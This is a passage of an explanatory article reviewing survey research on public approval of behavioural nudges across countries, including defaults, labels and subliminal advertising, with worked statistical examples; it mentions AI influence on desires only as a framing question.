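# When people approve of being nudged: the survey evidence and what it suggests about AI influence on desires

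## What a nudge is and how surveys ask about it

A nudge is a change in how options are presented that steers people's choices in a predictable direction without forbidding any option or changing its cost much. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularized the term in a 2008 book. The United Kingdom set up a Behavioural Insights Team in 2010, and by 2015 the United States, Germany and Australia had teams of their own. Since about 2012, researchers have asked people in more than twenty countries which nudges they approve of. Their findings also bear on the newer question of how far AI systems may go in steering their users or changing what their users want.

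### The definition, in a cafeteria

*Nudge* (Thaler and Sunstein, 2008) opens with a fictional example in which Carolyn runs the food services of a large city school system. Without changing the menus, she has some schools put the desserts first and others last, and she varies whether French fries or carrot sticks are at eye level. In the story, this shifts consumption of many items by as much as 25 percent. Thaler and Sunstein call Carolyn a choice architect, meaning someone who organises the setting in which others choose. The food has to go somewhere, so she has no neutral arrangement available. They define a nudge as any aspect of such a setting that changes behaviour predictably "without forbidding any options or significantly changing their economic incentives", and it must be easy and cheap to avoid. Placing fruit at eye level is a nudge under this definition, but banning junk food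 is not.

Read literally, the phrase about economic incentives would let an electric shock for choosing cake count as a nudge, because the shock costs no money. *Nudge and the Manipulation of Choice* (Hansen and Jespersen, 2013) raises this case and adopts a stricter definition from the philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch, under which a nudge also may not appreciably increase the time, trouble or social sanctions involved in choosing the alternatives.

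Suppose the manager of a workplace cafeteria wants customers to eat less sugar. She could ban sweets by taking them off the menu. She could add a surcharge to every dessert, which would discourage purchases the way a tax does. She could invite a dietitian to argue that people should eat less sugar, which is persuasion and relies only on reasons. Or she could use a nudge, keeping the menu and prices the same but changing how customers come across the sweets.

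The boundary between nudges and persuasion is the least settled. Sunstein (2016), in *Do People Like Nudges?*, counts warnings, reminders and information disclosure as nudges, while Tor (2026), in *A Better Nudge Definition for Behavioral Public Policy*, defines nudges by their behavioural mechanism, which excludes traditional information disclosure. Survey researchers have often used the broader definition. Their lists can include both public education campaigns and defaults (the options people get if they do nothing), so people's liking for information may account for much of a high average approval rating for "nudges".

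### Deliberative, automatic and transparent nudges

Researchers divide nudges in the wider sense mainly by the kind of thinking they engage. Thaler and Sunstein describe a fast, effortless Automatic System, which people use to duck when a ball flies at them, and a slow, deliberate Reflective System, which they use to multiply 411 by 37. Psychologists call these System 1 and System 2. This picture is a simplification. In *Nudgeability*, de Ridder, Kroese and van Gestel (2021) note that specialists now speak of two types of reasoning rather than two systems.

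A deliberative nudge informs people or prompts them to think. In the cafeteria this could be a nutrition label on every dish. The customer reads how much sugar a muffin contains, weighs that against wanting it, and decides; if she doesn't read the label, it has no effect. An automatic nudge works without this reflection. The manager moves the sweets from the till to a shelf round the corner, and customers take fewer because they reach for what is in front of them. Many papers call these "System 2 nudges" and "System 1 nudges", respectively. Jung and Mellers (2016), in *American attitudes toward nudges*, point out that people may process a lurid warning on a cigarette packet automatically, even though it takes the form of information. A photograph of rotting teeth above the dessert shelf would be a similar case.

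Either kind can be transparent, meaning that the person can see, or is told, what the nudge is for and how it works. Labels usually are transparent, but the purpose of moving sweets may be less obvious. Sunstein (2018) observes in *Misconceptions about nudges* that anyone can see where the food is in a cafeteria, yet customers may not realise that someone arranged it to promote healthy choices. The manager can tell them with a sign: "We have moved the sweets to help you eat less sugar." The nudge is still automatic, because the sweets are still round the corner, but it is now transparent. Michaelsen (2024), in *Transparency and nudging*, reviews two field studies in which researchers rearranged food to favour healthier choices and disclosed that they had done so. Neither study detected any effect of the disclosure on what people chose.

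Michaelsen proposes that a disclosure meant to guard against manipulation should state at least that a nudge is present and what its aim is. This is stricter than the publicity principle, which Thaler and Sunstein take from the philosopher John Rawls and which requires only that a government be able and willing to defend its policy in public. Our manager could satisfy that principle without putting a sign at the shelf if she were prepared to explain the nudge at a staff meeting.

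Transparency and mode of thinking are separate features of a nudge, but studies often vary them together. *Decisional enhancement and autonomy* (Felsen, Castelo and Reiner, 2013) compares "overt" with "covert" influences, where "overt" means that people are both aware of the influence and able to process it consciously. If people prefer labels to having sweets moved, either feature could be the reason.

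### Higher-order desires and "as judged by themselves"

A higher-order desire is a desire about one's own desires. For example, a customer at the till may want a doughnut but wish she didn't. Felsen and colleagues count a decision as autonomous if it fits the person's higher-order desires, she had enough time and information to reflect, and no covert outside influence shaped it. Hidden nudges are hard to judge by these conditions because they can meet one while breaking another. Moving the sweets without telling the customer is a covert influence, which counts against her autonomy, but it may also help her eat the lunch she wishes she wanted.

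Thaler and Sunstein's test for nudges that aim to benefit the person nudged is whether they make choosers better off "as judged by themselves", rather than as judged by whoever designs the nudge. Sunstein (2017), in *'Better Off, As Judged By Themselves'*, compares such a nudge to a GPS device, which picks a route to the driver's chosen destination. The test is easy to apply to someone who already wanted to eat less sugar and welcomes the help. It is harder to apply to Sunstein's example of Gretchen, who knowingly eats high-calorie lunches and likes them a lot. After her employer makes salad and fruit the most visible items in the cafeteria, she starts choosing those and likes them a lot too. This is a case of desire change, influence that alters what a person wants, and Sunstein and the economist Robert Sugden disagree about how useful the test is in such cases.

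### Why researchers began to ask

Nudges drew ethical objections early on. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron worried about what happens to people's dignity and self-respect when others manipulate so many of their choices, even for their own good. Hansen and Jespersen list several charges critics have made, including that nudging is manipulation, that its techniques "work best in the dark", that it encourages technocrats to abuse their power, and that it impairs people's ability to make moral choices for themselves. Felsen and colleagues report the worry that nudgers cannot know enough about the people they steer. For example, an employee may stay out of a pension plan because of her considered beliefs about investing, and an employer who arranges the options to draw her in subverts those beliefs. Sunstein replies to such charges that nudges leave people free to choose differently, and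 that labels and warnings even strengthen their capacity to choose.

Both camps claimed to speak for the public, but hardly anyone had asked people what they thought. When Felsen and colleagues ran their survey, they knew of no earlier study of whether the public finds overt or covert influence more acceptable.

Sunstein grants that answers to such questions cannot settle whether nudges are ethical, since respondents may be hasty, confused or poorly informed. He thinks the answers still matter, mainly because officials in a democracy will pay attention to them. In practice, strong objections act as a veto, and broad approval gives officials permission to proceed. He adds that the judgment of people who might be nudged is some evidence about the ethics, and that a commitment to self-government gives officials a reason to listen, especially when they are unsure whether a policy is good.

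### Three ways of putting the question

In the simplest format, respondents say whether they approve of a hypothetical policy. Reisch and Sunstein (2016), in *Do Europeans like nudges?*, showed respondents in six countries 15 policies, one per screen, and asked each time, "Do you approve or disapprove of the following hypothetical policy?" There was no middle option. One of the policies would require large supermarket chains to keep the checkout area free of sweets. Reisch and Sunstein deliberately kept the descriptions bare and named no party or leader behind the policies. Percentages from such a survey are easy to read, but someone who barely approves is counted the same as someone who is enthusiastic. Neighbouring questions can also affect the answers. In five of the six countries the items were part of a larger commercial survey, and the Danish one also covered soft drinks, coffee machines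 and hearing aids.

Researchers can use a rating scale to record how strongly people feel. Jung and Mellers asked Americans whether they would support each policy and let them answer yes, no or maybe. Those who said yes rated their support from 0 (not sure) to 3 (certain), those who said no rated their opposition from 0 down to −3, and every "maybe" was scored as 0. A score of 0 can therefore mean a hesitant yes, a hesitant no or "it depends on the details". Respondents also rated each nudge from 0 to 6 on six perceptions, such as threat to autonomy and effectiveness, so the researchers could see which perceptions were associated with support.

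Other rating scales measure something slightly different. *The acceptability of behavioural interventions in financial decision-making*, a study of 684 members of a Dutch consumer panel, used a five-point scale from "very bad idea" to "very good idea". It also averaged four ratings into an index, covering whether using an intervention was acceptable, whether it was manipulative, whether it aroused resistance and whether it threatened freedom of choice. The seven interventions had means between 2.83 and 3.67 on this index, which also runs from 1 to 5.

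In a paired-vignette design, researchers compare the responses of groups that read versions of a short story differing in one feature. Felsen and colleagues wrote five such pairs and gave each respondent a single version at random; 2,775 people passed the comprehension check. In the eating pair, respondents imagined choosing between two job offers, one from a company with a programme to encourage healthy eating. In one version, the company's cafeteria had made unhealthy foods less convenient to reach, and in the other it displayed the nutritional content of all its foods. Respondents rated, on a nine-point scale, how the programme would affect their likelihood of taking the job.

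Because each respondent saw only one version, they could not easily guess the hypothesis and adjust their answers to fit it. Felsen and colleagues also asked 155 new people to compare the two cafeterias side by side. The gap between labels and moved food was 0.52 points in this format and 0.48 with separate groups, so the format made little difference here.

A question about a job offer differs from one about public policy. Someone can favour moving the sweets in canteens across the country but not want it done in her own. Sunstein acknowledges that approving of nudges in general differs from wanting to be nudged oneself, though he expects people to answer both questions the same way for health nudges.

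### Why 60 percent and 3.2 out of 5 can be the same result

Results in these formats cannot be converted into one another. Suppose 100 customers rate the decision to move the sweets from 1 (strongly against) to 5 (strongly in favour). Sixty choose 4 and forty choose 2. The mean is (60 × 4 + 40 × 2) / 100 = 3.2, barely above the midpoint of 3, and a reader might call these customers lukewarm. If the manager had asked the same customers, with the same opinions, for a yes or no, sixty would have said yes, and she could report that a clear majority approves.

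Either figure can also come from quite different opinions, as these invented cases show:

| Ratings by 100 customers | Share choosing 4 or 5 | Mean out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 choose 4, 40 choose 2 | 60% | 3.2 |
| 60 choose 5, 40 choose 2 | 60% | 3.8 |
| 60 choose 4, 40 choose 1 | 60% | 2.8 |
| 20 choose 4, 80 choose 3 | 20% | 3.2 |

With the ratings in the bottom row, a yes-or-no question would force the eighty undecided customers to choose, and approval could be anywhere from 20 to 100 percent. Dividing the average rating of 3.2 by five gives 64 percent, but the scale starts at 1, so 3.2 is 55 percent of the way up it. Even that figure is a position on the scale, not the share of people who approve.

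Differences in wording also make surveys harder to compare. Some researchers ask whether people support a policy and others whether they find it acceptable, and a customer may accept the moved sweets without supporting the move. Sunstein gives an example from another field where framing matters a lot. People firmly deny that young lives should count for more than old ones, yet most would rather save 70 children under five than 75 people over eighty. Comparisons are safest within a single study, where respondents answer the same question about the labels and the sweets. Across studies, the direction of a difference is a more reliable guide than its size.

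## Which nudges majorities approve of in different countries

*Acceptable Behaviour?*, a 2012 report by Branson, Duffy and colleagues for the polling company Ipsos MORI, describes a survey of about 18,500 adults in 24 countries. In November 2010, respondents rated increasingly forceful measures that government could take on smoking, unhealthy food, saving for retirement and sustainable living. On average across the four subjects, 92 percent supported providing information, 87 percent supported incentives, 69 percent supported laws that restrict a behaviour or make it more expensive, and 62 percent supported outright bans. Yet half also agreed that government should not get involved in such choices. On pensions, 36 percent of respondents wanted enrolment to be compulsory and also wanted government to stay out of what people save.

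Support for providing information ranged from 82 percent in the United States to 98 percent in Indonesia. Support for bans varied far more, averaging 33 percent in the United States and 87 percent in India and Saudi Arabia. The survey is less useful on nudges because few of its questions describe one. Automatic enrolment in a pension with a right to opt out is a nudge under Thaler and Sunstein's definition, but Branson and colleagues classed it as a restriction and averaged support for it with support for a tax on unhealthy food and a ban on smoking in public places.

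Better evidence comes from the 15-policy questionnaire that Reisch and Sunstein used in six European countries in September 2015. Sunstein, Reisch and Rauber (2017), in *A World-Wide Consensus on Nudging?*, used it in eight more countries at the end of 2016: Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, Japan, Russia, South Africa and South Korea.

### The 15 policies and the respondents

Six of the policies inform people: campaigns against childhood obesity and against phone use while driving, cinema messages against smoking and overeating, calorie labels in chain restaurants, warnings on very salty products, and "traffic light" labels that mark food as healthy or unhealthy. Four are opt-out defaults. Two enrol households with a green energy supplier, one adds a carbon charge of about 10 euros to air tickets, and one puts a 50-euro donation to the Red Cross or another good cause on tax returns. Two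 policies rearrange shops; one gives healthy food a prominent place, and the other keeps sweets away from the checkout. Another requires people getting a driving licence to say whether they want to be organ donors.

The other two are not nudges, because a weekly meat-free day in public canteens takes an option away, and subliminal advertising in cinemas works only if people fail to notice it. Sunstein and colleagues included the advertising deliberately, expecting people to reject it.

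Most of the policies place a duty on a business, such as a restaurant chain or an electricity provider. This may raise public approval of the policies. In the Ipsos survey, 88 percent supported laws aimed at companies, far more than supported similarly forceful laws aimed at individuals.

Respondents in both studies could only approve or disapprove. In Europe, the market research company GfK used quotas for gender, age and region to sample about 1,000 people per country and 2,000 in the United Kingdom. Translators put the English questionnaire into each language, and native speakers translated it back to check the meaning.

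The eight-country study, with about 1,000 respondents in each country, also had quotas for education. The polling firm Qualtrics could not find enough people with little schooling in China, Russia, South Africa and South Korea, so the researchers loosened the education quotas in every country and instead gave more weight to answers from under-represented groups. The weighting made little difference to the results. Approval of healthy food placement in Japan rose from 42 to 47 percent, and no other result moved by more than 3 points. However, weighting cannot make up for the absence of people who are not online, and in poorer countries an online panel is likely to be richer and better connected than the population.

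The researchers also screened out careless respondents. They dropped anyone who finished in less than half the median time and added two test items. In one, respondents had to click "3". In the other, they had to click "approve", but the two answers were in reverse order, so anyone who had been clicking the top button throughout would fail.

With 1,000 respondents, chance alone can move a result near 50 percent by about 3 points in either direction. A policy that 49 percent of respondents approve of may therefore have majority support in the population.

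### From information campaigns to opt-out charges

Sunstein and colleagues presented the eight-country results as bar charts, but exact figures for three of the countries follow from a later replication. Kasdan (2018), in *Do Koreans Like Being Nudged?*, put most of the same policies to 462 South Koreans. For each policy he printed his own approval rate and a t-score comparing it with the rates in earlier surveys. A t-score divides the gap between two results by the gap's standard error, a measure of how much chance could move it:

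t = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two approval rates, p is the rate in both samples combined, and n₁ and n₂ are the sample sizes. Only p₂ is unknown, so we can solve for it. For calorie labels, the 89 percent approval that Kasdan found and his t-score of 2.22 against the United Kingdom imply a British rate of 85 percent, which is what Reisch and Sunstein report. The same method gives 47 percent for healthy food placement in Japan, which matches the figure from Sunstein and colleagues.

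The rows for Japan, South Korea and China below come from this calculation. Kasdan made no comparison with the other five countries in that study. The European and American rows come from Reisch and Sunstein. The American figures are originally from an earlier survey by Sunstein that included 13 of the 15 policies.

| Percent approving | Childhood obesity campaign | Calorie labels | Healthy food in a prominent place | Organ donor question | Opt-out carbon charge | Opt-out donation |
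|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 89 | 86 | 78 | 72 | 40 | 48 |
| United Kingdom | 88 | 85 | 74 | 71 | 46 | 25 |
| France | 89 | 85 | 85 | 62 | 34 | 29 |
| Germany | 90 | 84 | 63 | 49 | 43 | 23 |
| United States | 82 | 87 | 56 | 70 | 36 | 27 |
| Hungary | 82 | 74 | 59 | 54 | 18 | 37 |
| Denmark | 82 | 63 | 48 | 62 | 35 | 14 |
| Japan | 83 | 85 | 47 | 47 | 43 | 33 |
| South Korea | 92 | 95 | 72 | 57 | 69 | 60 |
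| China | 94 | 92 | 89 | 60 | 77 | 83 |

Campaigns about children's diets and about using a phone while driving are close to uncontroversial. At least 76 percent approved of each in every European country surveyed, and Sunstein and colleagues found overwhelming support in all eight countries they studied. The three food labels averaged 78 percent approval in Europe. But not every campaign wins majority approval. Cinema messages against smoking and overeating had 77 percent approval in Italy but only 40 percent in Hungary and 35 percent in Denmark. Only 31 percent of Kasdan's respondents approved of a campaign encouraging mothers of young children to stay at home.

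Green energy is the most popular use of a default on the list. Approval for requiring large electricity providers to enrol customers automatically ranged from 55 percent in Denmark to 74 percent in Italy. Approval was zero to eight points higher when the government would only encourage providers to do so. Customers get the same default either way, so respondents presumably disliked compelling companies, though most did not mind it much. Majorities in the eight-country study also approved of both versions. Respondents were not told what green electricity would cost them, and Sunstein and colleagues expect approval to fall if people are told that it costs more.

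Neither of the two opt-out charges had majority approval in any of the six European countries, the United States or Japan. Reisch and Sunstein think people object to losing money they have not agreed to give. They describe the opposition as substantial everywhere, which overstates it in Italy, where 48 percent accepted the donation. Majorities in China and South Korea approved of both charges, and Brazilians were also more favourable than most.

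The two charges lower the average approval reported for defaults. Reisch and Sunstein group the four opt-outs with healthy food placement and the organ donor question, and they report average approval of 54.8 percent for the category. Without the charges, the average is about 66 percent. A reader who saw only the category average could conclude that Europeans are split over defaults, when most of them like some defaults and dislike others.

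Majorities in most countries approve of changing where shops place food. Among the European countries, only Denmark lacked a majority for healthy food placement, and only Hungary lacked one for sweet-free checkouts, at 44 percent. In Britain, 82 percent supported sweet-free checkouts. Japanese respondents rejected both policies, with 35 percent in favour of sweet-free checkouts. Even the meat-free canteen day, which is a restriction, won majorities in Italy, France, Germany and Britain, but only 30 percent of Danish and 28 percent of Japanese respondents approved of it.

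The ranking of countries differed most from the usual order on the organ donor question. Although the question does not steer people towards either answer, just under half of respondents in Germany approved of it, and majorities in Japan and Russia opposed it. Chinese and South Korean respondents approved of nearly all the other nudges at very high rates, but they were less likely to approve of this one than Italians, Britons or Americans. Sunstein and colleagues suspect that something in Russia's political and cultural background explains the result there, but they do not know what.

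### Three groups of countries

Sunstein and colleagues sort the countries from all these surveys into three groups. In "principled pro-nudge nations", majorities approve of nudges they think have legitimate aims and fit most people's interests and values, and they reject others. This is the largest group, containing Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, the United Kingdom and the United States, as well as Brazil, Russia and South Africa with some qualifications. In the "cautiously pro-nudge nations" of Denmark, Hungary and Japan, majorities usually approve too, but approval rates are lower. China and South Korea are "overwhelmingly pro-nudge nations", where large majorities approve of almost every nudge on the list.

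The researchers had not expected three groups and defined them after seeing the results, so the boundaries are partly a matter of judgement. Average approval across all 15 policies in the European data was 71 percent in Italy, 69 in the United Kingdom, 66 in France, 63 in Germany, 56 in Hungary and 51 in Denmark. Germany is 8 points below Italy, which is in the same group, and 7 points above Hungary, which is in a different one. The break is somewhat clearer in the number of policies that majorities approved, which was nine of the 15 in both Denmark and Hungary and between 11 and 13 in the other four countries.

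Japan had the lowest approval of the eight countries on 13 policies. The exceptions were the carbon charge, where Russia's approval was lower, and the opt-out donation, where Canada's was. Compared with Europeans, Japanese respondents were reluctant mainly about policies that change what shops and canteens put in front of people. They approved of calorie labels as often as Britons did, and of the opt-out donation more often than Britons, Germans or the French.

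The researchers think low trust in government best explains the results in Hungary. This explanation doesn't fit Denmark well, since Danes trust their government more than most Europeans do. Reisch and Sunstein guess that controversial health policies in Denmark, including a tax on saturated fat, may have made people there wary.

For *Trusting Nudges?* (2018), Sunstein, Reisch and Kaiser repeated the questionnaire in Denmark, Germany, South Korea and the United States and added data from Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium. Approval in Denmark, Germany and South Korea had changed little since the earlier surveys, and each country stayed in its group. After the researchers adjusted for 30 characteristics of the respondents, including age, income, political views and trust in institutions, the share of policies approved was still about 7 percentage points lower among Danes than among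 Americans, and about 14 points higher among South Koreans. The measured characteristics therefore do not fully explain the differences between these countries.

### Russia, China and South Korea

Before the eight-country study, nobody had asked people in authoritarian countries what they thought of nudges. Sunstein and colleagues tentatively expected very high approval in both China and Russia. They thought respondents might fear punishment for disapproving, even though the survey promised anonymity, or might be unused to disagreeing with government policy.

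The expectation held for China but not for Russia, where answers resembled those in the United States and Europe. Russia's result is more surprising because Russians were among the strongest supporters of outright bans in the Ipsos survey, at 75 percent on average. The other country with very high approval was South Korea, a democracy where crowds were protesting against President Park Geun-hye during the fieldwork. Authoritarian rule is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for very high approval.

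Sunstein and colleagues worry that the Chinese figures may be inflated by what the economist Timur Kuran calls preference falsification, in which people misreport their views because of social or political pressure. They mention that the Chinese government's plans to score its citizens might lead someone to approve, online, of anything it proposes. They also offer more innocent explanations. Air pollution was severe that winter, and 23 Chinese cities issued red alerts in December 2016, which may have increased enthusiasm for environmental policies. People accustomed to mandates and bans may find a nudge mild by comparison, and many may also trust their government.

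The variation in the Chinese answers is evidence against the idea that people approved of everything to be safe. Approval was 94 percent for the obesity campaign, 77 percent for the carbon charge, 73 percent for sweet-free checkouts and 60 percent for the organ donor question. On the last of these, four in ten were willing to disapprove of a proposed law. Milder pressure could still have raised every figure, and a survey that records only stated approval cannot measure by how much.

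The South Korean result is also uncertain, because Kasdan's replication found much lower approval. In it, 35 percent approved of healthy food placement, against 72 percent in the eight-country study, and 9 percent approved of an opt-out donation, against 60 percent. His respondents do not represent the country, because he recruited them through his own networks and they passed the survey on to others. He also adapted the wording to Korea and named UNICEF as the charity. Kasdan thinks sample quality and translation explain part of the gap. The two larger surveys used quotas and deserve more weight, but the 50-point difference on donations suggests that South Korean approval may depend heavily on who answers and how the question is worded.

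### Subliminal advertising

One item on the list was a law requiring cinemas to show subliminal advertisements against smoking and overeating. The question explained that such advertisements "go by so quickly that people are not consciously aware of them". Reisch and Sunstein regard subliminal advertising as a defining example of manipulation, because it influences people without engaging their conscious judgment.

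The questionnaire also includes an item on open cinema messages, which differs from the item on hidden messages only in that nothing is concealed. The aim, the place and the duty on cinemas are the same. The figures for Japan, South Korea and China again come from Kasdan's t-scores.

| Percent approving | Open messages in cinemas | Subliminal advertisements | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 77 | 54 | 23 |
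| United Kingdom | 67 | 49 | 18 |
| France | 66 | 40 | 26 |
| Germany | 63 | 42 | 21 |
| United States | 53 | 41 | 12 |
| Hungary | 40 | 37 | 3 |
| Denmark | 35 | 25 | 10 |
| Japan | 58 | 44 | 14 |
| South Korea | 93 | 75 | 18 |
| China | 92 | 90 | 2 |

Hiding the messages lowered approval in all ten countries, usually by 10 to 26 points. The drop was very small in Hungary and China, because most Hungarians disliked the messages even when they were shown openly and nearly all Chinese respondents accepted them even when they were hidden.

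In Europe as a whole, 42.5 percent approved of the subliminal version. The researchers had expected people to reject it, but this proved wrong more often outside Europe. In their text, Sunstein and colleagues report that majorities disapproved in Canada, Japan and Russia and approved in Australia, Brazil and South Africa. The working paper names South Africa twice, first with China as a country with overwhelming approval and then among those with ordinary majorities. The first mention is almost certainly a slip for South Korea, where 75 percent approved. On that reading, majorities in six of the 15 countries backed subliminal advertising: Australia, Brazil, China, Italy, South Africa and South Korea. British opinion was evenly divided.

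Sunstein and colleagues say they did not foresee this and cannot explain it. Perhaps subliminal advertising does not trouble people in some countries, or perhaps they think that reducing smoking and obesity justifies a method they would otherwise reject. Where only a minority approves, often more than 40 percent, the researchers suggest treating that share as an upper limit on how many people will accept a violation of autonomy for a good cause. This assumes that respondents saw the advertisements as a violation, but some may have doubted that the advertisements would have any effect.

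In nine of the ten countries in the table, more people approved of the subliminal advertisements than of the opt-out donation, and in Hungary the two tied at 37 percent. People who forget to opt out lose 50 euros, but they can at least see the sum on their tax return. Many respondents evidently considered taking money by default worse than manipulation they would never notice.

### Gender, age and politics

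Both research teams estimated how approval varies with personal characteristics. They scored each respondent on each category of policy by the percentage of its policies that the person approved of. They then ran a multilevel regression, which lets each country have its own average score and estimates how much a characteristic such as gender raises or lowers the score within countries.

Women approved of nudges more than men. In Reisch and Sunstein's European data, the gap was about 2 points for campaigns, 3 for labels, and 5 each for defaults and subliminal advertising. It was 8 points for the category containing sweet-free checkouts and meat-free days. In the eight-country data, the gap was smaller for most categories and absent for information campaigns. When Sunstein and colleagues combined surveys from 16 countries, women approved more in every country except China, where men approved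 slightly more and approval among both was between 80 and 90 percent. Kasdan and Lee (2020), who asked South Koreans about 38 policies, also found significant differences between women and men.

The most likely reason is that the list consists mainly of health and environmental policies. The researchers guess that nudges encouraging boxing, gambling or hunting would reverse the pattern.

Age made a modest difference, and its direction depended on the policy. In the eight-country data, support among people aged 65 was about 3 points higher than among people aged 25 for labels and other mandatory information, about 2 points lower for defaults, and nearly 8 points higher for sweet-free checkouts and meat-free days. Reisch and Sunstein write that older Europeans tended to favour defaults as well, but their regression table shows support for defaults falling with age, as in the later study.

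Political differences were also mostly small. Across the eight countries, respondents placed themselves on a seven-point scale from liberal to conservative. With each step towards the conservative end, approval of labels, defaults and the two food restrictions fell by less than 1 point, and approval of subliminal advertising rose by about 1.5. In Europe, approval in every category was between 3 and 8 points lower among people who had voted for populist parties or had not voted than among conservative voters. Green voters approved somewhat more than conservative voters did of defaults, a category that includes green energy, and of the category with the meat-free day. They were 20 points less likely to accept subliminal advertising, by far the largest political difference in the study.

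Both measures of politics are crude, because Reisch and Sunstein had to sort dozens of national parties into a few families and "liberal" means different things in different countries. Americans are more divided by party on these policies than Europeans are. Democrats are often more supportive, but most Republicans also approve of most of the policies.

Approval also varied with people's habits in the data that Sunstein and colleagues collected in 2017 and 2018. Smokers were about 7 points less likely than non-smokers to approve of subliminal advertising against smoking and overeating. People who often ate meat were less favourable to a meat-free day, and frequent drinkers approved less of the nudges overall. People who were more concerned about the environment showed higher approval in every category. The 30 personal characteristics and the respondents' countries together accounted for only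 about 17 percent of the variation in overall approval.

### How much depends on the country

The regressions also estimate how much of the variation in approval lies between countries. This share, called the intraclass correlation, is the variance of the country averages divided by the total variance. In the eight-country study it ranged from 2.4 percent for information campaigns to 11.8 percent for defaults, so the remaining 88 to 98 percent of the variation was among people living in the same country.

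Approval can differ widely between countries even when those differences account for only a small percentage of the variance in answers, because yes-or-no answers vary so much between individuals. Suppose that half of a set of countries have 40 percent approval of some policy and the other half have 60 percent. The overall rate is 50 percent, so the variance of a yes-or-no answer is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Each country is 0.1 away from the overall rate, so the variance between countries is 0.1² = 0.01, or 4 percent of the total. If the approval rates were 30 and 70 percent instead, the share would still be only 16 percent.

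In the eight-country study, 44 percent of respondents in Japan and 90 percent in China approved of subliminal advertising, which was measured with a single yes-or-no question. Even so, country explained only 10.1 percent of the variation in individual answers. Where someone lives is therefore a poor guide to that person's answer, but an official still needs to know the country to predict whether a majority will approve.

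The shares also depend on which countries are sampled. For defaults, Reisch and Sunstein found a share of 4.3 percent among six European countries, while Sunstein and colleagues found 11.8 percent among eight countries. The larger share is unsurprising because the eight include China and South Korea, where majorities accepted the opt-out charges that most other publics reject. With only six or eight countries, adding or removing one could change the estimate considerably.

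## Whether the nudge serves the person's own goals

Knowing a person's country doesn't help much in predicting whether she approves of a nudge, so most of the explanation must lie in how individuals differ. One likely difference is whether the nudge helps them get what they want. Researchers have tested several versions of this idea, and the results depend on what "fits my goals" means.

Suppose the cafeteria manager has moved the sweets round the corner, and four customers approve. Anna thinks the country should eat less sugar, so she shares the policy's aim, although she never buys sweets. Ben has high blood sugar, so the nudge benefits him. Clara has been trying to give up her afternoon chocolate and wants help. David has no view about his own diet, but he believes most people want to be healthy, so he thinks the nudge fits most people's values.

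These reasons do not always apply together. Ben might benefit from the move and still resent it. Anna would lose nothing if the manager banned sweets altogether, so her approval is weak evidence that customers want to be nudged themselves.

David's reason is close to the one Reisch and Sunstein give for why some policies won majorities in their European survey and others did not. This explanation is plausible, but the survey did not test it, because it did not ask respondents what they thought most people valued.

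### Sharing the aim

Researchers in Sweden measured agreement with a policy's goal separately from support for the policy. They asked 537 adults to rate from 1 to 7 how far they agreed with each of five goals: more green electricity, healthier diets for children, less flying, less spread of COVID-19 and more repayment of mortgages. Respondents then rated five ways of reaching each goal (a tax, a subsidy, information, a mandate and a nudge) and said how realistic they found these policies.

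For each of the 25 policies, the researchers estimated how well agreement with the policy's goal predicted its rating, holding constant gender, age, education, individualistic views and perceived realism. Agreement predicted support for taxes, information and mandates on all five goals, but support for nudges on only two.

Agreeing with the goal may matter more for nudges than this suggests. People who agreed with a goal also found the policies much more realistic. On flying, they rated the policies' realism at 4.7 on average, compared with 2.4 among people who rejected the goal. If agreeing with a goal makes policies seem more realistic, holding realism constant removes part of the effect of agreement.

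People who reject a goal may also mind a nudge less because they can ignore it. Those who rejected the goal rated the nudge above the tax on four of the five goals, while those who agreed with the goal rated the tax above the nudge on three. However, the groups who rejected a goal were small, with 29 to 119 people.

A person can agree with a public goal without wanting to change anything in her own life. Van Gestel and colleagues (2021), in *Who accepts nudges?*, asked 301 British adults about their own motives for eating either a healthy diet or a sustainable one, with each person asked about only one of the two. The respondents then rated three nudges an employer might use to encourage that diet at lunch: making orders vegetarian unless the employee asks otherwise, using smaller plates, and putting the healthier or more sustainable food first in the buffet.

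Respondents used sliders from 0 to 100 to rate how much they would accept, appreciate and support each nudge, and the average of the three ratings was its acceptability score. They used another slider to rate how far the nudge was in line with their own goal.

| Nudge | Mean acceptability | Mean fit with own goal | Correlation between the two | Effect of autonomous motivation on acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
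| Preferred food first | 71 | 56 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| Smaller plates | 50 | 47 | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| Vegetarian default | 43 | 41 | 0.81 | 0.29 |

The correlations are high. A correlation of 0.81 means the two ratings share about two thirds of their variation (0.81² = 0.66). But respondents gave both ratings of each nudge in the same sitting, and someone who dislikes a vegetarian default for any reason may also say it doesn't fit her goals.

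The last column is better evidence because it concerns people's motives for eating well rather than their opinion of the nudge. Autonomous motivation means acting for reasons a person endorses, such as wanting to take responsibility for their own health. Each figure shows the change in acceptability, in standard deviations, for a one-standard-deviation rise in autonomous motivation, with the other measured traits held constant. Autonomous motivation was the only trait that predicted acceptance of all three nudges. Controlled motivation, which includes eating well because of pressure from others, predicted acceptance of none.

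People who found it hard to eat well were no more likely to accept the nudges. Self-control made a difference only for smaller plates, which people with more self-control found more acceptable. The nudges therefore appealed to people who already wanted to eat that way, whether or not they struggled to do it. But all seven traits together explained only 7 to 22 percent of the variation in acceptability, so two people with the same motives could easily disagree about a nudge.

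### Benefiting oneself or benefiting others

A 2015 survey of the general population in Sweden and the United States compared pro-self nudges, which aim to benefit the person nudged, with pro-social nudges, which aim to benefit others. Respondents read short descriptions of policies and rated how acceptable each one was and how much it intruded on freedom of choice. Acceptance was generally high, and slightly higher in Sweden, but significantly lower for pro-social nudges. A majority also considered the nudges intrusive, so many must have accepted nudges they thought interfered with their freedom.

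This result fits the idea that people prefer nudges that benefit them, but the two categories contained different policies. A pro-social nudge may get less approval because of its subject or method rather than because it benefits other people.

Van Gestel and colleagues avoided this problem by describing the same three nudges with two different purposes. Overall, the nudges were about equally acceptable whether the employer wanted to promote health or sustainability. The one clear difference favoured the pro-social purpose. Smaller plates scored 55 when the aim was to reduce food waste and 46 when it was to improve health.

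However, on a scale from 0 (for myself) to 100 (for society), respondents placed sustainable eating at 48 and healthy eating at 16, so they did not see sustainable eating as something they did mainly for others. Acceptance might have been lower for a nudge whose purpose people saw as purely for others. Together, the two studies give only weak support to the claim that people favour nudges because they expect to benefit.

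### Wanting help with one's own behaviour

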